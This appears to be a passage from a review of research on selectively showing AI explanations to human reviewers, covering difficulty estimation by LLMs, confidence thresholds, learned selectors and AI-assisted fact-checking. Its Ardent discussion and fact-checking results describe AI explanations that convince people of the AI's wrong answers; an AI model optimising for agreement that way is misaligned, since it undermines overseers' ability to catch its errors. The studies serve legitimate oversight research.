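In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 21 models rate the difficulty of questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading exam and two parts of the SAT. The models could see the correct answers. The average correlation between a model's difficulty ranking and the students' was 0.28. GPT-4.1 had the highest correlation, 0.44, while the more capable GPT-5 had 0.34.

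Li and colleagues attribute this to a "curse of knowledge". On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third for people. Telling a model to act like a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Averaging its ratings across four prompts (no role, weak student, average student and strong student) helped more, raising GPT-5's correlation to 0.47. The researchers think the averaging smoothed out noise and that the models weren't really imitating students.

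The models' ratings were also poor predictors of which questions the models got wrong. When a question a model got wrong was paired with one it got right, the model had rated the missed question as harder just 56% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. These ratings therefore can't replace the classifier's probabilities as a measure of model uncertainty.

*Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (Brant, Kühn and Pang, 2026) reports similar results for ten models on 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high school exam. The best correlation was 0.37. Every model underestimated the difficulty, OpenAI's o3 by about three points on a ten-point scale. Adding a constant to each rating corrects the average but doesn't change the order, so a trigger that selects the tenth of posts rated hardest for explanation would still choose the same posts.

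Wang and colleagues found that a newer model, GPT-5.4, identified only 3 of the 65 hard questions in their test and labeled 37 of them easy. GPT-4.1 identified 28 of them and wrongly labeled 7 other questions hard. Prompting a model to answer as a weak student usually made it better at spotting hard questions and worse at spotting easy ones.

The findings on exam questions may not fully apply to hate speech, because a model trained on a great deal of online abuse might be able to predict which jokes people miss. Ni and colleagues' results on Gab posts are somewhat more encouraging, though they concern disagreement rather than error. The curse of knowledge probably still applies, however. If a current model easily interprets the joke about Alabama, there is no obvious reason it would rate the post as hard, even though nearly half of unaided reviewers missed it. A better classifier may therefore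 be a worse guide to human difficulty, because it will be confident about more of the posts that people misread.

### Measures that need the answer first

Researchers often study difficulty with two other measures that a live trigger can't use. One is training dynamics, a record of the probability that the model gives to the correct label after each pass through the training data. If this probability stays low, the post is hard to learn or mislabeled, and if it swings up and down, the post is probably ambiguous.

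Usable information measures how much the text of a post helps a model reach the correct label. It compares two models, one that reads the post and one that sees no text and can only guess from how common each label is. In bits,

usable information = log₂ (probability of the correct label with the text ÷ probability without it).

Suppose 10% of posts are toxic. If the model reads a toxic post and gives "toxic" a probability of 0.8, the text has supplied log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.1), or 3 bits. A second toxic post that gets a probability of only 0.05 is much harder for the model. The result is −1 bit, which means that reading the post made the model's prediction worse.

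Both measures require the correct label, which the reviewer of a new post has yet to decide. Training dynamics also require the post to have been in the training data. Both measures are still useful offline, for instance to find mislabelled posts or to choose easy and hard posts for an experiment like *BiasX*. A platform could also train a model to predict them from the text, but it would need to test those predictions too.

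### Confident errors

Any trigger that relies on confidence will miss comments that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Better calibration reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is 98% confident about 900 comments and 60% confident about 100. It makes 18 mistakes on the first group and 40 on the second. A trigger that shows explanations only for the second group misses 18 of the 58 mistakes, or 31%.

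Calibration matters most when a fixed cut-off triggers explanations, such as explaining every comment the model classifies with less than 70% confidence. An overconfident classifier will put too few comments below the cut-off. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, with larger groups given more weight.

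A trigger that always explains the most uncertain tenth of comments only needs the comments to be ranked correctly by uncertainty, and the ranking can be good even when calibration is bad. Kivlichan and colleagues also trained their classifiers with focal loss, which gives easy examples less weight. On Wikipedia comments, this raised the ordinary classifier's calibration error from 2.5% to 14.9%, but the chance that a wrong verdict had higher uncertainty than a correct one also rose, from 92.3% to about 94%.

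Some kinds of comment are especially likely to produce confident errors. Kivlichan and colleagues mention slurs that a group has reclaimed and replies that argue against abuse, which a classifier may misjudge because it has learned to treat certain words as toxic wherever they appear. Toxic comments without offensive words cause the opposite mistake. They score near 0, so neither the uncertainty rule nor the toxicity rule sends them to moderators.

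Even if a trigger caught the confident errors, ordinary highlights might not expose them. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) took texts that a small neural network had classified with more than 90% confidence, showed people only the fragments that had most influenced the network, and asked them to guess each text's category. A score of 1 meant people confidently chose the network's answer, and −1 meant they confidently chose another. With LIME, a highlighting method similar to SHAP, product reviews scored 0.74 when the network was right and 0.64 when it was wrong, so the fragments were nearly as convincing for its confident mistakes as for its correct answers.

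The results were hardly more encouraging for uncertain predictions, where the network was less than 70% confident. Participants saw the network's probabilities and the evidence for and against its answer, then tried to name the true category. When the network was wrong, they usually were too. None of the seven highlighting methods prevented this significantly better than randomly chosen fragments. Unlike moderators, participants never saw the full text, so the experiment probably understates how well people can correct a model. Still, selecting the cases a model gets wrong does not help if the explanation then gives reviewers reasons to accept the wrong answer.

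A platform can estimate how many hard cases its trigger misses by having experienced moderators recheck a random sample of the posts left unexplained. The sample has to be random because picking posts that look suspicious would miss the same cases again.

### The 1,000-post queue with an imperfect detector

Suppose that in the earlier queue of 100 hard posts and 900 easy ones, a detector catches 70 of the hard posts and also flags 90 of the easy ones. Reviewers then see 160 expert explanations. If these work as well as they did in *BiasX*, the gain is 35 × 0.072 + 35 × 0.077, or about 5.2 more correct decisions, down from 7.5 with a perfect detector. At 4.3 seconds each, the explanations take 688 seconds. Each additional correct decision therefore takes about 132 seconds of reviewer time, up from 58.

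The table also includes a detector that performs as well as GPT-4.1 did on Wang and colleagues' exam questions. GPT-4.1 found 43% of the hard questions and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the others. Nobody has shown that it would do as well on toxic posts.

| Detector | Hard posts explained | Easy posts explained | Extra correct decisions | Seconds for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100 | 0 | 7.5 | 58 |
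| Catches 70%, wrongly flags 10% | 70 | 90 | 5.2 | 132 |
| GPT-4.1's rates on exam questions | 43 | 41 | 3.2 | 113 |
| 160 posts picked at random | 16 | 144 | 1.2 | 577 |
| Explain everything | 100 | 900 | 7.5 | 577 |

At half a cent a second, each extra correct decision costs 66 cents with the 70% detector, up from 29 cents. A site that values a correct decision at a dollar should still use the detector, but one that values it at 50 cents shouldn't. If the one-point drop in accuracy on easy posts in *BiasX* was real, the 90 false alarms also lead to 0.9 fewer correct decisions, which raises the cost to about 80 cents.

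The price of each extra correct decision is the perfect detector's price divided by the share of explained posts that are actually hard, which here is 70 out of 160, or 44%. That share depends heavily on how many hard posts the queue contains. If only 20 posts in 1,000 were hard, the same detector would catch 14 of them and flag 98 easy ones, so the share would be 12.5% and each extra correct decision would take 462 seconds and cost $2.31. A platform should find out how common hard posts are in its queue before buying a better detector.

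These figures also assume that explanations would have helped equally on the posts the detector misses. Explanations might have helped more there, because a detector based on the classifier's confidence tends to miss toxic posts without insults. Expert explanations made a large difference on one such post, the *BiasX* post about makeup and clothes.

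## Product reviews, law-school questions and quiz games: letting a system choose the explanation

A confidence threshold is the simplest trigger to build, because the system applies one fixed cut-off to every item. A system can instead learn from reviewers' results which explanation to show on each item. Researchers have tried both, mostly on tasks that are easier to score than toxic posts, such as product reviews and quiz questions. The fixed threshold changed how readily people agreed with the model but didn't make them more accurate. The learned rules did better, though usually with information that a moderation team wouldn't have.

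### One answer or two

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested a display that changed with the model's confidence. It always highlighted the words that supported the model's answer. When the model wasn't confident, it also highlighted, in a second colour, the words that supported the next most likely answer. The display was meant to combine two approaches from a pilot on beer reviews, where explaining both answers had worked better than explaining one only when the model was wrong. Sekwenz and colleagues later proposed much the same idea for illegal posts.

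In the main experiment, crowdworkers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered LSAT questions. About 100 people saw each display. The experiment used items on which the model and unaided people were about equally accurate. In most earlier studies, the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted, so people could improve just by copying it. In this experiment, the model was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set. People earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by copying the model.

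Every display showed the model's confidence. The threshold was the median confidence, 89.2% for beer reviews and 88.9% for book reviews, so half of the reviews got highlights for one answer and half got highlights for both. The threshold detected errors well, since the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set included seven of the model's eight errors.

Even so, people were no more accurate with the adaptive display than with confidence alone on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 82% of the time unaided and 89% with the model's answer and confidence, which left little for highlights to add. The researchers also tested adaptive highlights that one researcher had chosen by hand, picking the most convincing phrase for each side, and these did no better than the software's.

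The adaptive display made people less likely to agree with the model on low-confidence items, as intended, but this didn't help. With only two possible labels, disagreeing with the model means choosing the other one, and the model was wrong on seven of the 25 low-confidence reviews and right on the other 18 (72%). Suppose the display lowers agreement by 10 percentage points on all of them. People then get 0.7 more of the model's errors right and 1.8 more of its correct answers wrong, a net loss of 1.1 correct decisions. To break even, the display would have to lower agreement more than two and a half times as much on the errors as on the correct answers, so making people more suspicious of the model in general isn't enough.

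The second colour also added little information, because it appeared whenever the confidence score fell below the cut-off, and the score was already on the screen. In a sample of written comments, 90 people mentioned using the confidence score, and 27% of them described their own cut-off for trusting the model, mostly between 80% and 100%.

People still liked the adaptive display. When it used the hand-picked phrases, 70% of those judging beer reviews called the model's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. As in *BiasX*, anyone choosing an explanation by survey would have picked one that made no measurable difference to accuracy.

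The LSAT result looks odd next to the 24-point gain that Cohen and colleagues later measured on the same kind of question. The content of the explanations may account for the difference. No software of the time could explain an LSAT answer well, so one of Bansal's team shortened a prep book's explanation of each correct answer and wrote supporting arguments for the wrong ones in the same tone. Readers saw arguments for only one or two of the four options, whereas ChatGPT-5's explanations in the later experiment covered every option. If the content is the reason, the LSAT result is evidence against those particular explanations more than against changing the display according to the system's confidence.

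### How much the highlights could have added

Guo and colleagues reanalysed the two sets of product reviews. The adaptive display raised accuracy by about 1 point on book reviews and lowered it by about 1 point on beer reviews, but both margins of error include zero. This could be because the explanations contained nothing that people needed, or because people failed to use something useful in them.

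To separate these, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reader who knows how often each pattern in the data goes with each true label. First they show this reader only the decisions that people made without explanations, and work out how often the reader could name the right label. Then they add the explanations. In symbols,

potential gain = R(decisions and explanations) − R(decisions only),

where R is the ideal reader's accuracy. The potential gain is what the explanation could contribute by itself, beyond what people had already worked out. It can be zero even when the explanation carries some information, because information has value here only if it changes the answer. The second colour is an example. An ideal reader who sees it learns that the model is unsure, but the model is still probably right, so the reader's best guess stays the same.

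On the product reviews, the potential gain was close to zero for every kind of explanation except the single-answer highlights on books. On the fake hotel reviews, highlights and similar examples could supply between about a quarter and two-fifths of the information that people's own decisions lacked, and people did become more accurate. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers should first pilot a task without explanations, then choose explanations that add something to the decisions people already make.

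That is good advice for anyone designing a trigger, since a platform can estimate the potential gain separately for easy and hard posts before showing a moderator anything. The actual gain can exceed the estimate, though, because explanations can also help people notice what is already in the text. Even randomly placed highlights made people more accurate on the hotel reviews. A low potential gain is a reason to expect little from an explanation, but a trial with people would still have to confirm it. The reanalysis also left out the LSAT questions, where people had much more room to improve.

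### A selector for quiz players

Bansal and colleagues picked their threshold without testing others and allowed only two displays. In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) let a learning system make the whole choice of which explanations to show. Their task was Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of four or five clues, from the most obscure to the easiest. The words appear one at a time, and a player buzzes in to answer, gaining ten points if right and losing five if wrong. Each player gets only one try per question.

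A small language model guessed along with the player and updated its guess every four words. The player always saw the current guess. The system could add any of these:

- the model's top five guesses with their confidence scores
- the four most similar questions from the training data
- highlights on the words of the question that mattered most to the guess
- the same words highlighted in the similar questions
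- a colour that advised the player to buzz or wait, which the researchers called Autopilot

Some combinations make no sense, such as highlighting similar questions that aren't shown. That leaves five ways to combine highlights and similar questions. Each can appear with or without the list of guesses, and with or without Autopilot, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations, including one that shows only the guess.

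Before each question, the selector predicted how well the player would do with each combination. It used a numerical summary of the question's text and 14 other features. Some described the model, such as the gap in confidence between its top guesses. Others described the player's record so far, including accuracy and how early the player usually buzzed. The rest described the explanations, such as how much of the question the highlights covered. The selector then picked a combination and kept it until the question ended.

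Feng and Boyd-Graber trained the selector to maximize expected wins rather than accuracy alone, because a right answer is worth little if an opponent has already buzzed. Expected wins weights each right answer by the chance of beating an opponent to it, estimated from records of past games. A right answer counts 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. The measure does roughly what the rule v × D > w × t + g does for a moderator. An explanation that helps the player but takes too long to read scores lower, so the selector learns to avoid it without anyone setting a value for time.

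### How the bandit learns

Unlike a threshold, the selector has to learn what a combination does by showing it, and each time it shows a poor one, the player does worse. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but trying every machine equally wastes money on the bad ones. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before each pull, and the best machine depends on that information.

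The method that Feng and Boyd-Graber used, LinUCB, gives every combination a score:

predicted result + α × uncertainty of the prediction.

The prediction is a weighted sum of the features, with weights learned from earlier results. The uncertainty is large if the selector has rarely tried the combination in similar circumstances, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts. The selector always picks the combination with the highest total of prediction and uncertainty term. In an invented example, it predicts 0.20 expected wins for question highlights alone, with an uncertainty term of 0.01, and 0.17 for highlights with similar questions, with a term of 0.05. The totals are 0.21 and 0.22, so it picks the second combination even though the first has the higher prediction. If the player does badly, the prediction for that combination drops. The uncertainty shrinks whatever the result, and the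 selector soon stops trying combinations that don't work.

### Twenty crowdworkers and twenty experts

In the first experiment, 20 crowdworkers each played 60 questions alone. Some had the selector, and the others had either a fixed display or a random combination on each question. In the second, 20 trivia enthusiasts played 144 newly written questions against each other in a live tournament. They moved between three rooms based on their results so that opponents were well matched.

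In both experiments, the selector led to more expected wins than any other display. For the experts, it was clearly better than showing everything, and the gap widened as the game went on. Experts with the selector also did better than the model playing alone. For the crowdworkers, the selector was only slightly better than showing everything, and they did about as well with it as the model did alone. Players whose only extra help was Autopilot did worse than the model alone, so they weren't just following the model's advice.

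The selector also beat random combinations, so the choice of explanation seems to have mattered, not just the variety. This comparison matters for selective explanation in general, because a display that changes from item to item might keep people alert whatever it shows.

The samples are very small, though. If the crowdworkers were spread evenly over the five displays that involved a player, each display had about four people, so one strong player could raise a group's average a lot. The paper reports no significance tests.

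It's also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing explanations case by case. Over the tournament, the selector came to rank question highlights first, similar questions second and the list of guesses third. A selector could beat the display that shows everything mostly by learning to drop the least useful explanation, regardless of the question. A fixed display of highlights alone would have tested this, but the researchers left out most fixed combinations to limit the number of groups. They had some reason to do so, because showing everything had improved accuracy the most in their earlier 2019 experiment.

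No group saw explanations selected by difficulty alone. Feng and Boyd-Graber argue that rules of thumb for adapting explanations are suboptimal, but they didn't test one. Their selector received the model's confidence and the question's text, so it could have learned to give more help on hard questions if that had helped. The paper reports how often the selector chose each explanation but not for which questions, so the experiment isn't evidence for or against showing explanations only on hard cases.

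The selector's slow learning may explain the crowdworkers' small gain. In the tournament, the selector at first ranked the list of guesses highest, perhaps because that list is the easiest explanation to understand, and took about 60 questions to reach its final ranking. The crowdworkers had finished playing by then.

### Selectors that fit one person

Three other systems learn which help to give, and they differ mainly in what they learn from.

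In *Optimising Human-AI Collaboration by Learning Convincing Explanations*, Chan, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2023) built Ardent, a system that learns the order in which to offer explanations. Their 32 participants named the objects in 70 small, blurry pictures chosen to be hard for both people and the model. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the model's answer and could click through up to five kinds of explanation, including highlighted regions and similar pictures. Ardent kept a large set of guesses about how strongly each kind swayed each participant. For each picture, it drew one guess at random, favouring those that fitted the participant's past choices, and ordered the explanations accordingly.

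| Display | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 50.0% |
| Person alone | 72.5% |
| Explanations in random order | 76.1% |
| The person's stated favourite only | 75.7% |
| Order chosen by Ardent | 83.4% |

People with Ardent also looked at 31.4% fewer explanations than people who got them in random order. This result matters most to a platform because it suggests that better selection can both raise accuracy and reduce reading. Giving people their stated favourites worked no better than a random order, which is another reason to distrust surveys of what reviewers like.

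Ardent learns only from whether the person's final choice matches the model's, and its stated aim is to make the two match as often as possible. Because it doesn't require right answers, it is easy to run on a live queue, where they are scarce. But that aim is worrying in a tool that supports oversight. Chan and colleagues expect a good explanation to convince people when the model is right and to expose its mistakes when it is wrong, and Ardent's aim does not reward exposing mistakes. People in this experiment must have been selective, since copying a model that was right half the time would have pulled their accuracy down towards 50%. If a model wrote fluent reasons for its errors, Ardent would have much more persuasive explanations to choose from, and it would count each wrongly convinced moderator as a success.

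*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does use right answers. Its tool, Modiste, is a contextual bandit that learns from scratch for each person. It chooses among whole forms of help, such as a model's answer or other people's votes, rather than kinds of explanation. The most successful version looks up the eight most similar items the person has already judged, calculates their error rate under each form of help, and usually picks the form with the lowest rate. With two forms of help, picking the lowest rate is the same as showing help whenever the estimated D is positive.

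The researchers tested Modiste on 80 people. Thirty of them sorted pictures of animals, with either no help, a model's label or a summary of earlier annotators' votes. The researchers had blurred the pictures of four of the five animals, made the model right only on deer and cats, and made the votes informative only on some of the others. Modiste's personalised choices led to fewer errors than any fixed form of help. The other 50 people answered exam questions, with or without answers from an early GPT-3.5 model, which was right on 29% of the mathematics questions and on 87% to 91% of the questions in three other subjects. On the exam questions, Modiste did no better on average than always showing the model's answer, although it often learned to hide the model's mathematics answers from people who were good at mathematics.

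Modiste clearly outperformed the alternatives when the researchers had made the wrong help nearly useless, but only matched them when the differences between forms of help arose more naturally. Explanations of toxic posts probably resemble the second case, since the largest gains in *BiasX* were under 8 points. Bhatt and colleagues note that designers can assign a penalty to each form of help, which would make the tool account for reading time, but they counted only errors in their experiments.

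*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest tests. "Offline" means that the system learns from data collected beforehand and then stops learning. Participants read a description of an invented person and chose the better of two sets of exercises. First, 142 people each answered 24 such questions with different kinds of help: none, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both. The researchers sorted the situations into 64 types and recorded which kind of help worked best in each.

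Reinforcement learning can trade a worse result now for a better one later. Buçinca and colleagues turned this off when the goal was accuracy, so this version is in effect a table of the most accurate form of help for each type of situation. In two tests, with 316 and 964 people, those who got the help the table selected were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. In the second test, they were also more accurate than people who got help chosen at random. The highest accuracy with the table was 77%, in a group where the AI alone would have scored 73%.

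These gains depend on information a live system can't have, because one of the features that defined the 64 types was whether the AI was right. The learned table mostly showed the AI's advice when it was right and hid it when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and say they did it to keep the experiment clean. The hard posts in *BiasX* raised the same problem. A live system would have to use the AI's confidence instead. With the threshold from the product reviews, hiding the model's advice on the 25 uncertain reviews would remove seven wrong suggestions and 18 right ones.

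The experiments also tried to teach people the task, using a second version of the table, with planning ahead switched on, that was meant to improve how well people later did without help. This version helped less reliably. In the first test, people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking learned more with it than with the accuracy version, but the difference disappeared in the second test. When the advice was behind a button, people who enjoy effortful thinking opened it 52% of the time and the others 21%, so two moderators with the same button can get very different amounts of help.

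### What a learned trigger needs

A threshold needs the model's confidence and one number. The learned systems need much more, as the table shows.

| System | What it learned from | Needs right answers? | Adapts to each person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold (Bansal and colleagues) | Nothing, as the cut-off was the median | No | No |
| Quizbowl selector (Feng and Boyd-Graber) | 60 or 144 questions per player | Yes | Yes |
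| Ardent (Chan and colleagues) | 70 pictures per person | No | Yes |
| Modiste (Bhatt and colleagues) | 60 questions or 100 pictures per person | Yes | Yes |
| Exercise advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | About 3,400 answers from 142 people | Yes, and whether the AI was right | By type of person |

Correct answers are the hardest data to get. A quiz game can check each response immediately, but a moderation team may not learn whether a decision was right until weeks later, if at all. Its appeals records also leave out mistakes that nobody contests.

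To explore, Modiste chose help at random for each person's first 25 items, more than a third of the 60 exam questions, and made one choice in ten at random after that. On a live queue, some of those random choices would give a moderator a display that earlier results already suggest is worse. The offline method avoids this by collecting its data in advance, but it can't detect later changes. The Quizbowl players' shift from the list of guesses to the highlights suggests that such changes happen, and slang and site rules change as well.

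The need for data on each reviewer is the strongest practical argument for something simpler. The earlier queue of 1,000 posts gives a sense of the numbers. With the 70% detector, expert explanations on 160 flagged posts produced 5.2 extra correct decisions, a gain of 3.3 points on those posts. A common rule of thumb for the number of answers needed to detect a gain of d is

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

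for each display, where p is the usual accuracy. With p at about 70% and d at 3.3 points, n is roughly 3,200, so a team would need about 6,400 decisions on flagged posts, half with explanations and half without. If an experienced moderator rechecks them at a minute each, for $18 an hour, the bill is around $1,900.

If a correct decision is worth a dollar, that trigger gains about $1.78 per 1,000 posts after the cost of reading time, even if the explanations are free. The pilot pays for itself after about 1.1 million posts. Running a separate pilot for each of 20 moderators raises the break-even point to more than 20 million. A bandit algorithm can act on weaker evidence than a formal test, but its data are just as noisy, and after 60 or 100 items it can reliably detect only large differences between displays.

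For most teams, a sensible middle course is to run one randomised pilot for the whole team, measure D at several levels of model confidence, and set the threshold where D becomes too small to justify reading the explanation. The pilot needs right answers and exploration only once, not continuously, and needs no record of each moderator. Bansal and colleagues suggested learning a better threshold from data but left it for later work. If D is negative at every level, the team also learns that it shouldn't show the explanations at all, which neither a median cut-off nor a selector rewarded for agreement would reveal.

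## Fact-checkers and clinicians: what to show when the AI is unsure

A confidence threshold picks out the items a model is likely to get wrong, but a designer still has to decide what to show reviewers on those items. Bansal and colleagues added highlights for the model's second choice, which didn't make people more accurate. A team at Google DeepMind gave people different parts of an AI fact-checker's work, and people did best when they saw the evidence it had gathered but not its conclusion. A team led from the University of Michigan hid an AI's output from clinicians where it was likely to mislead them, which prevented some mistakes but may have caused others.

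### Sending uncertain sentences to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied how well people and an AI can judge whether an AI-written sentence is true. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

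The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported each claim, and gave a verdict. For a sentence about strawberries and vitamin C, it might quote one page on how much vitamin C adults need and another on how much strawberries contain.

The researchers ran the AI 50 times on every sentence and threw out badly formatted answers, which left about 33 per sentence on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of remaining answers that matched it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 answers were "accurate", the confidence was 0.61. Confidence can't go below 0.5 because there are only two verdicts.

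Crowdworkers with no particular fact-checking skill judged the same sentences, and could search the web themselves. Each sentence got about five ratings. The researchers then tried a form of deferral in which the AI's verdict stood if its confidence was above 0.62, and otherwise the crowdworkers' majority vote decided. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 at or below 0.62 | The other 1,638 |
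|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |
| People's majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| Combination | 89.3% | 71.3% | about 92% |

(The paper's appendix puts the majority vote at 84.7% instead of 80.6%, but the AI is more accurate either way.)

People did about 11 points worse on the sentences where the AI had low confidence than on the others, while the AI did about 32 points worse. Deferring those sentences to human reviewers worked because people's performance dropped less than the AI's.

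The gain is modest and takes a lot of work. People got about 30 more of the 280 sentences right than the AI did. The crowdworkers averaged roughly 4.7 minutes per rating, so five ratings on each of 280 sentences take about 110 hours, or roughly 3.6 hours for each extra correct label. That might be worthwhile for labels used to train or test a model, but it would be far too much for an ordinary comment. Deferral also didn't correct the AI's confident mistakes. About 125 of its roughly 236 errors were on sentences above the threshold, where people's votes didn't count. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so 89.3% is probably a slight overestimate.

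### Nine kinds of help

Next, the researchers asked whether the AI could help people with the very sentences it was unsure about. This isn't obvious, because on those sentences it was less accurate than the people it would be helping. They recruited ten groups of crowdworkers. One group worked without help, and each of the others saw a different display:

- the AI's web searches and their results
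- the search results and the quotations the AI had selected from them as evidence
- one of six displays that combined the evidence and reasoning, the verdict and the confidence score in different ways
- a "debate", in which one complete AI answer argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate

Every display warned people that it could be misleading. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences. Jain and colleagues report some of these figures only as coefficients or in charts, so the ones marked "about" are converted from their statistical models and averages.

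| Display | All 280 | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | about 72% | about 64% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 67% | about 77% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 46% |
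| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

The AI's full argument was the most useful display when its verdict was right and among the most harmful when it was wrong. People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict gained about 15 points on the sentences the AI got right and lost about 16 on the ones it got wrong. Adding the confidence score didn't prevent this. The score was fairly well calibrated and low on all of these sentences, but people could still be persuaded by the AI's reasons when they saw a score barely above 50%.

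People shown only the search results and evidence gained 8 points when the AI's verdict was right and lost nothing when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI often found sound evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it. This fits the argument that an explanation helps when people can use it to check the answer. The system accepted only word-for-word quotations from the search results, so a rater could read one and decide whether it supported the sentence.

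The evidence for the overall gain is weaker than the evidence for overreliance. The 6-point gain over no help is statistically significant (p = .023), but the researchers made nine such comparisons. Even if none of the displays had any effect, the chance of at least one result that strong could be as high as a fifth. The evidence display was also clearly better than only two of the other eight displays, the debate and the verdict with confidence. By contrast, the drop when people saw a wrong verdict along with its reasoning is much too large to be due to chance.

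It's also hard to say which part of the AI's output causes overreliance. When the AI was wrong, showing only its verdict, or its reasoning without a verdict, lowered accuracy by about 4 to 8 points. Jain and colleagues don't count these drops as overreliance because they weren't statistically significant, but the largest was almost as large as the significant drop from showing the verdict with the AI's confidence.

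Debate worked less well for fact-checking than a similar display that Sekwenz and colleagues tested on illegal posts, where arguments for several provisions protected people from planted errors. It didn't help people when the AI was right, and didn't clearly hurt them when it was wrong, so they may have ignored it. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, and the researchers hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides.

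### When the verdict would be worth showing

The evidence display did better than the full argument partly because the AI was wrong so often on these sentences. Suppose the AI's verdict is right on a share m of sentences and each display works as well as it did here. Then

accuracy with evidence = 79.3 × m + 64 × (1 − m)

accuracy with evidence, reasoning and verdict = 86 × m + 45 × (1 − m).

People do better with the AI's verdict when m is above about 74% and worse with it when m is below that. So a trigger could show only evidence when confidence is low and add the verdict and reasoning when confidence is high.

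For fact-checking, though, this would be pointless. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences above the threshold, and by the same formula, people who saw its full argument would be right on only about 83%. Jain and colleagues found that some displays did better than evidence when the AI was more confident, but the AI alone did better still, so combining several kinds of help brought no benefit. The scheme makes more sense where a person has to decide every case, for example for legal reasons.

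### Time and money

All nine displays made people slower, even though people without help had to do their own searching. Jain and colleagues report the times only in a chart and a description in words. Raters who saw only the search results took longest, possibly because they had nothing else to read and so read the results more carefully. Evidence also added a lot of time, perhaps because people followed the links. Displays with the confidence score tended to take longer too.

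The earlier rule for when an explanation is worth showing also determines how much extra time is acceptable. If reviewers' time costs half a cent a second and a correct label is worth a dollar, a 6-point gain in accuracy justifies 12 seconds of reading. If the evidence adds a full minute, a correct label has to be worth at least $5. To take less time, a display would have to save people from opening the links, for instance by quoting enough of each page to settle the question.

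Paying people for accuracy didn't solve overreliance. The researchers repeated three of the experiments and offered to double the hourly pay of anyone who got at least 80% right. Among people without help, accuracy on the sentences the AI had misjudged rose from about 61% to 67%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. People who saw a wrong verdict with its reasoning still did much worse than people who saw neither. A bigger bonus had reduced overreliance in the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, but there a person who checked could see the line go through a wall, and a bonus can't make a misleading argument easier to spot.

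### Raters who have done it before

The researchers ran the evidence display again to collect enough ratings per sentence for majority votes. Combining these votes with the AI's confident verdicts brought accuracy on all 1,918 sentences to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the earlier votes without help. But they had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, and those people might have done better even without help.

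A further set of experiments suggests that they would have. The same pool of people rated the whole collection, either unaided or with one of three displays. Unaided individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. On the 280 uncertain sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% for the earlier unaided group. The raters' unaided accuracy had improved by more than any display had added.

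Help no longer raised accuracy on those 280 sentences. Showing the evidence made no clear difference, and people who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence were right 70.0% of the time, significantly less often than people who had no help. When the researchers combined majority votes with the AI's confident verdicts, total accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with evidence and 88.9% with the full output.

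Jain and colleagues attribute the improvement to practice, both on this task and on similar ones for other teams. This is likely but not certain, because they compared groups instead of following individuals. Good fact-checkers may have enjoyed the work and come back more often, which would also raise the average.

Either way, D had changed. The same display added 6 points for one group and nothing for a more skilled group from the same pool, on the same sentences. A platform that measures D only once, in a pilot with new moderators, could go on showing explanations after they stop helping. It needs to repeat the pilot as the team gains experience, and again when the model changes, because a better model will be unsure about different sentences.

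The last experiments are also evidence against using model uncertainty as the trigger. Help made people more accurate over the whole collection, even though it added nothing on the uncertain sentences. The gain must therefore have come mostly from sentences on which the AI was more confident and usually right. For these raters, D fell as the model became less certain, but the sentences on which the AI was more confident were also the ones that needed human review least.

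### Hiding the AI's output from clinicians

If a doubtful verdict misleads people, a simpler remedy is to hide it and show nothing instead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tried this in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* with 259 clinicians in nine American states, nearly all in hospital medicine. They tested whether people then decide as if the model didn't exist, which engineers often assume when they estimate the benefit of hiding a model's output.

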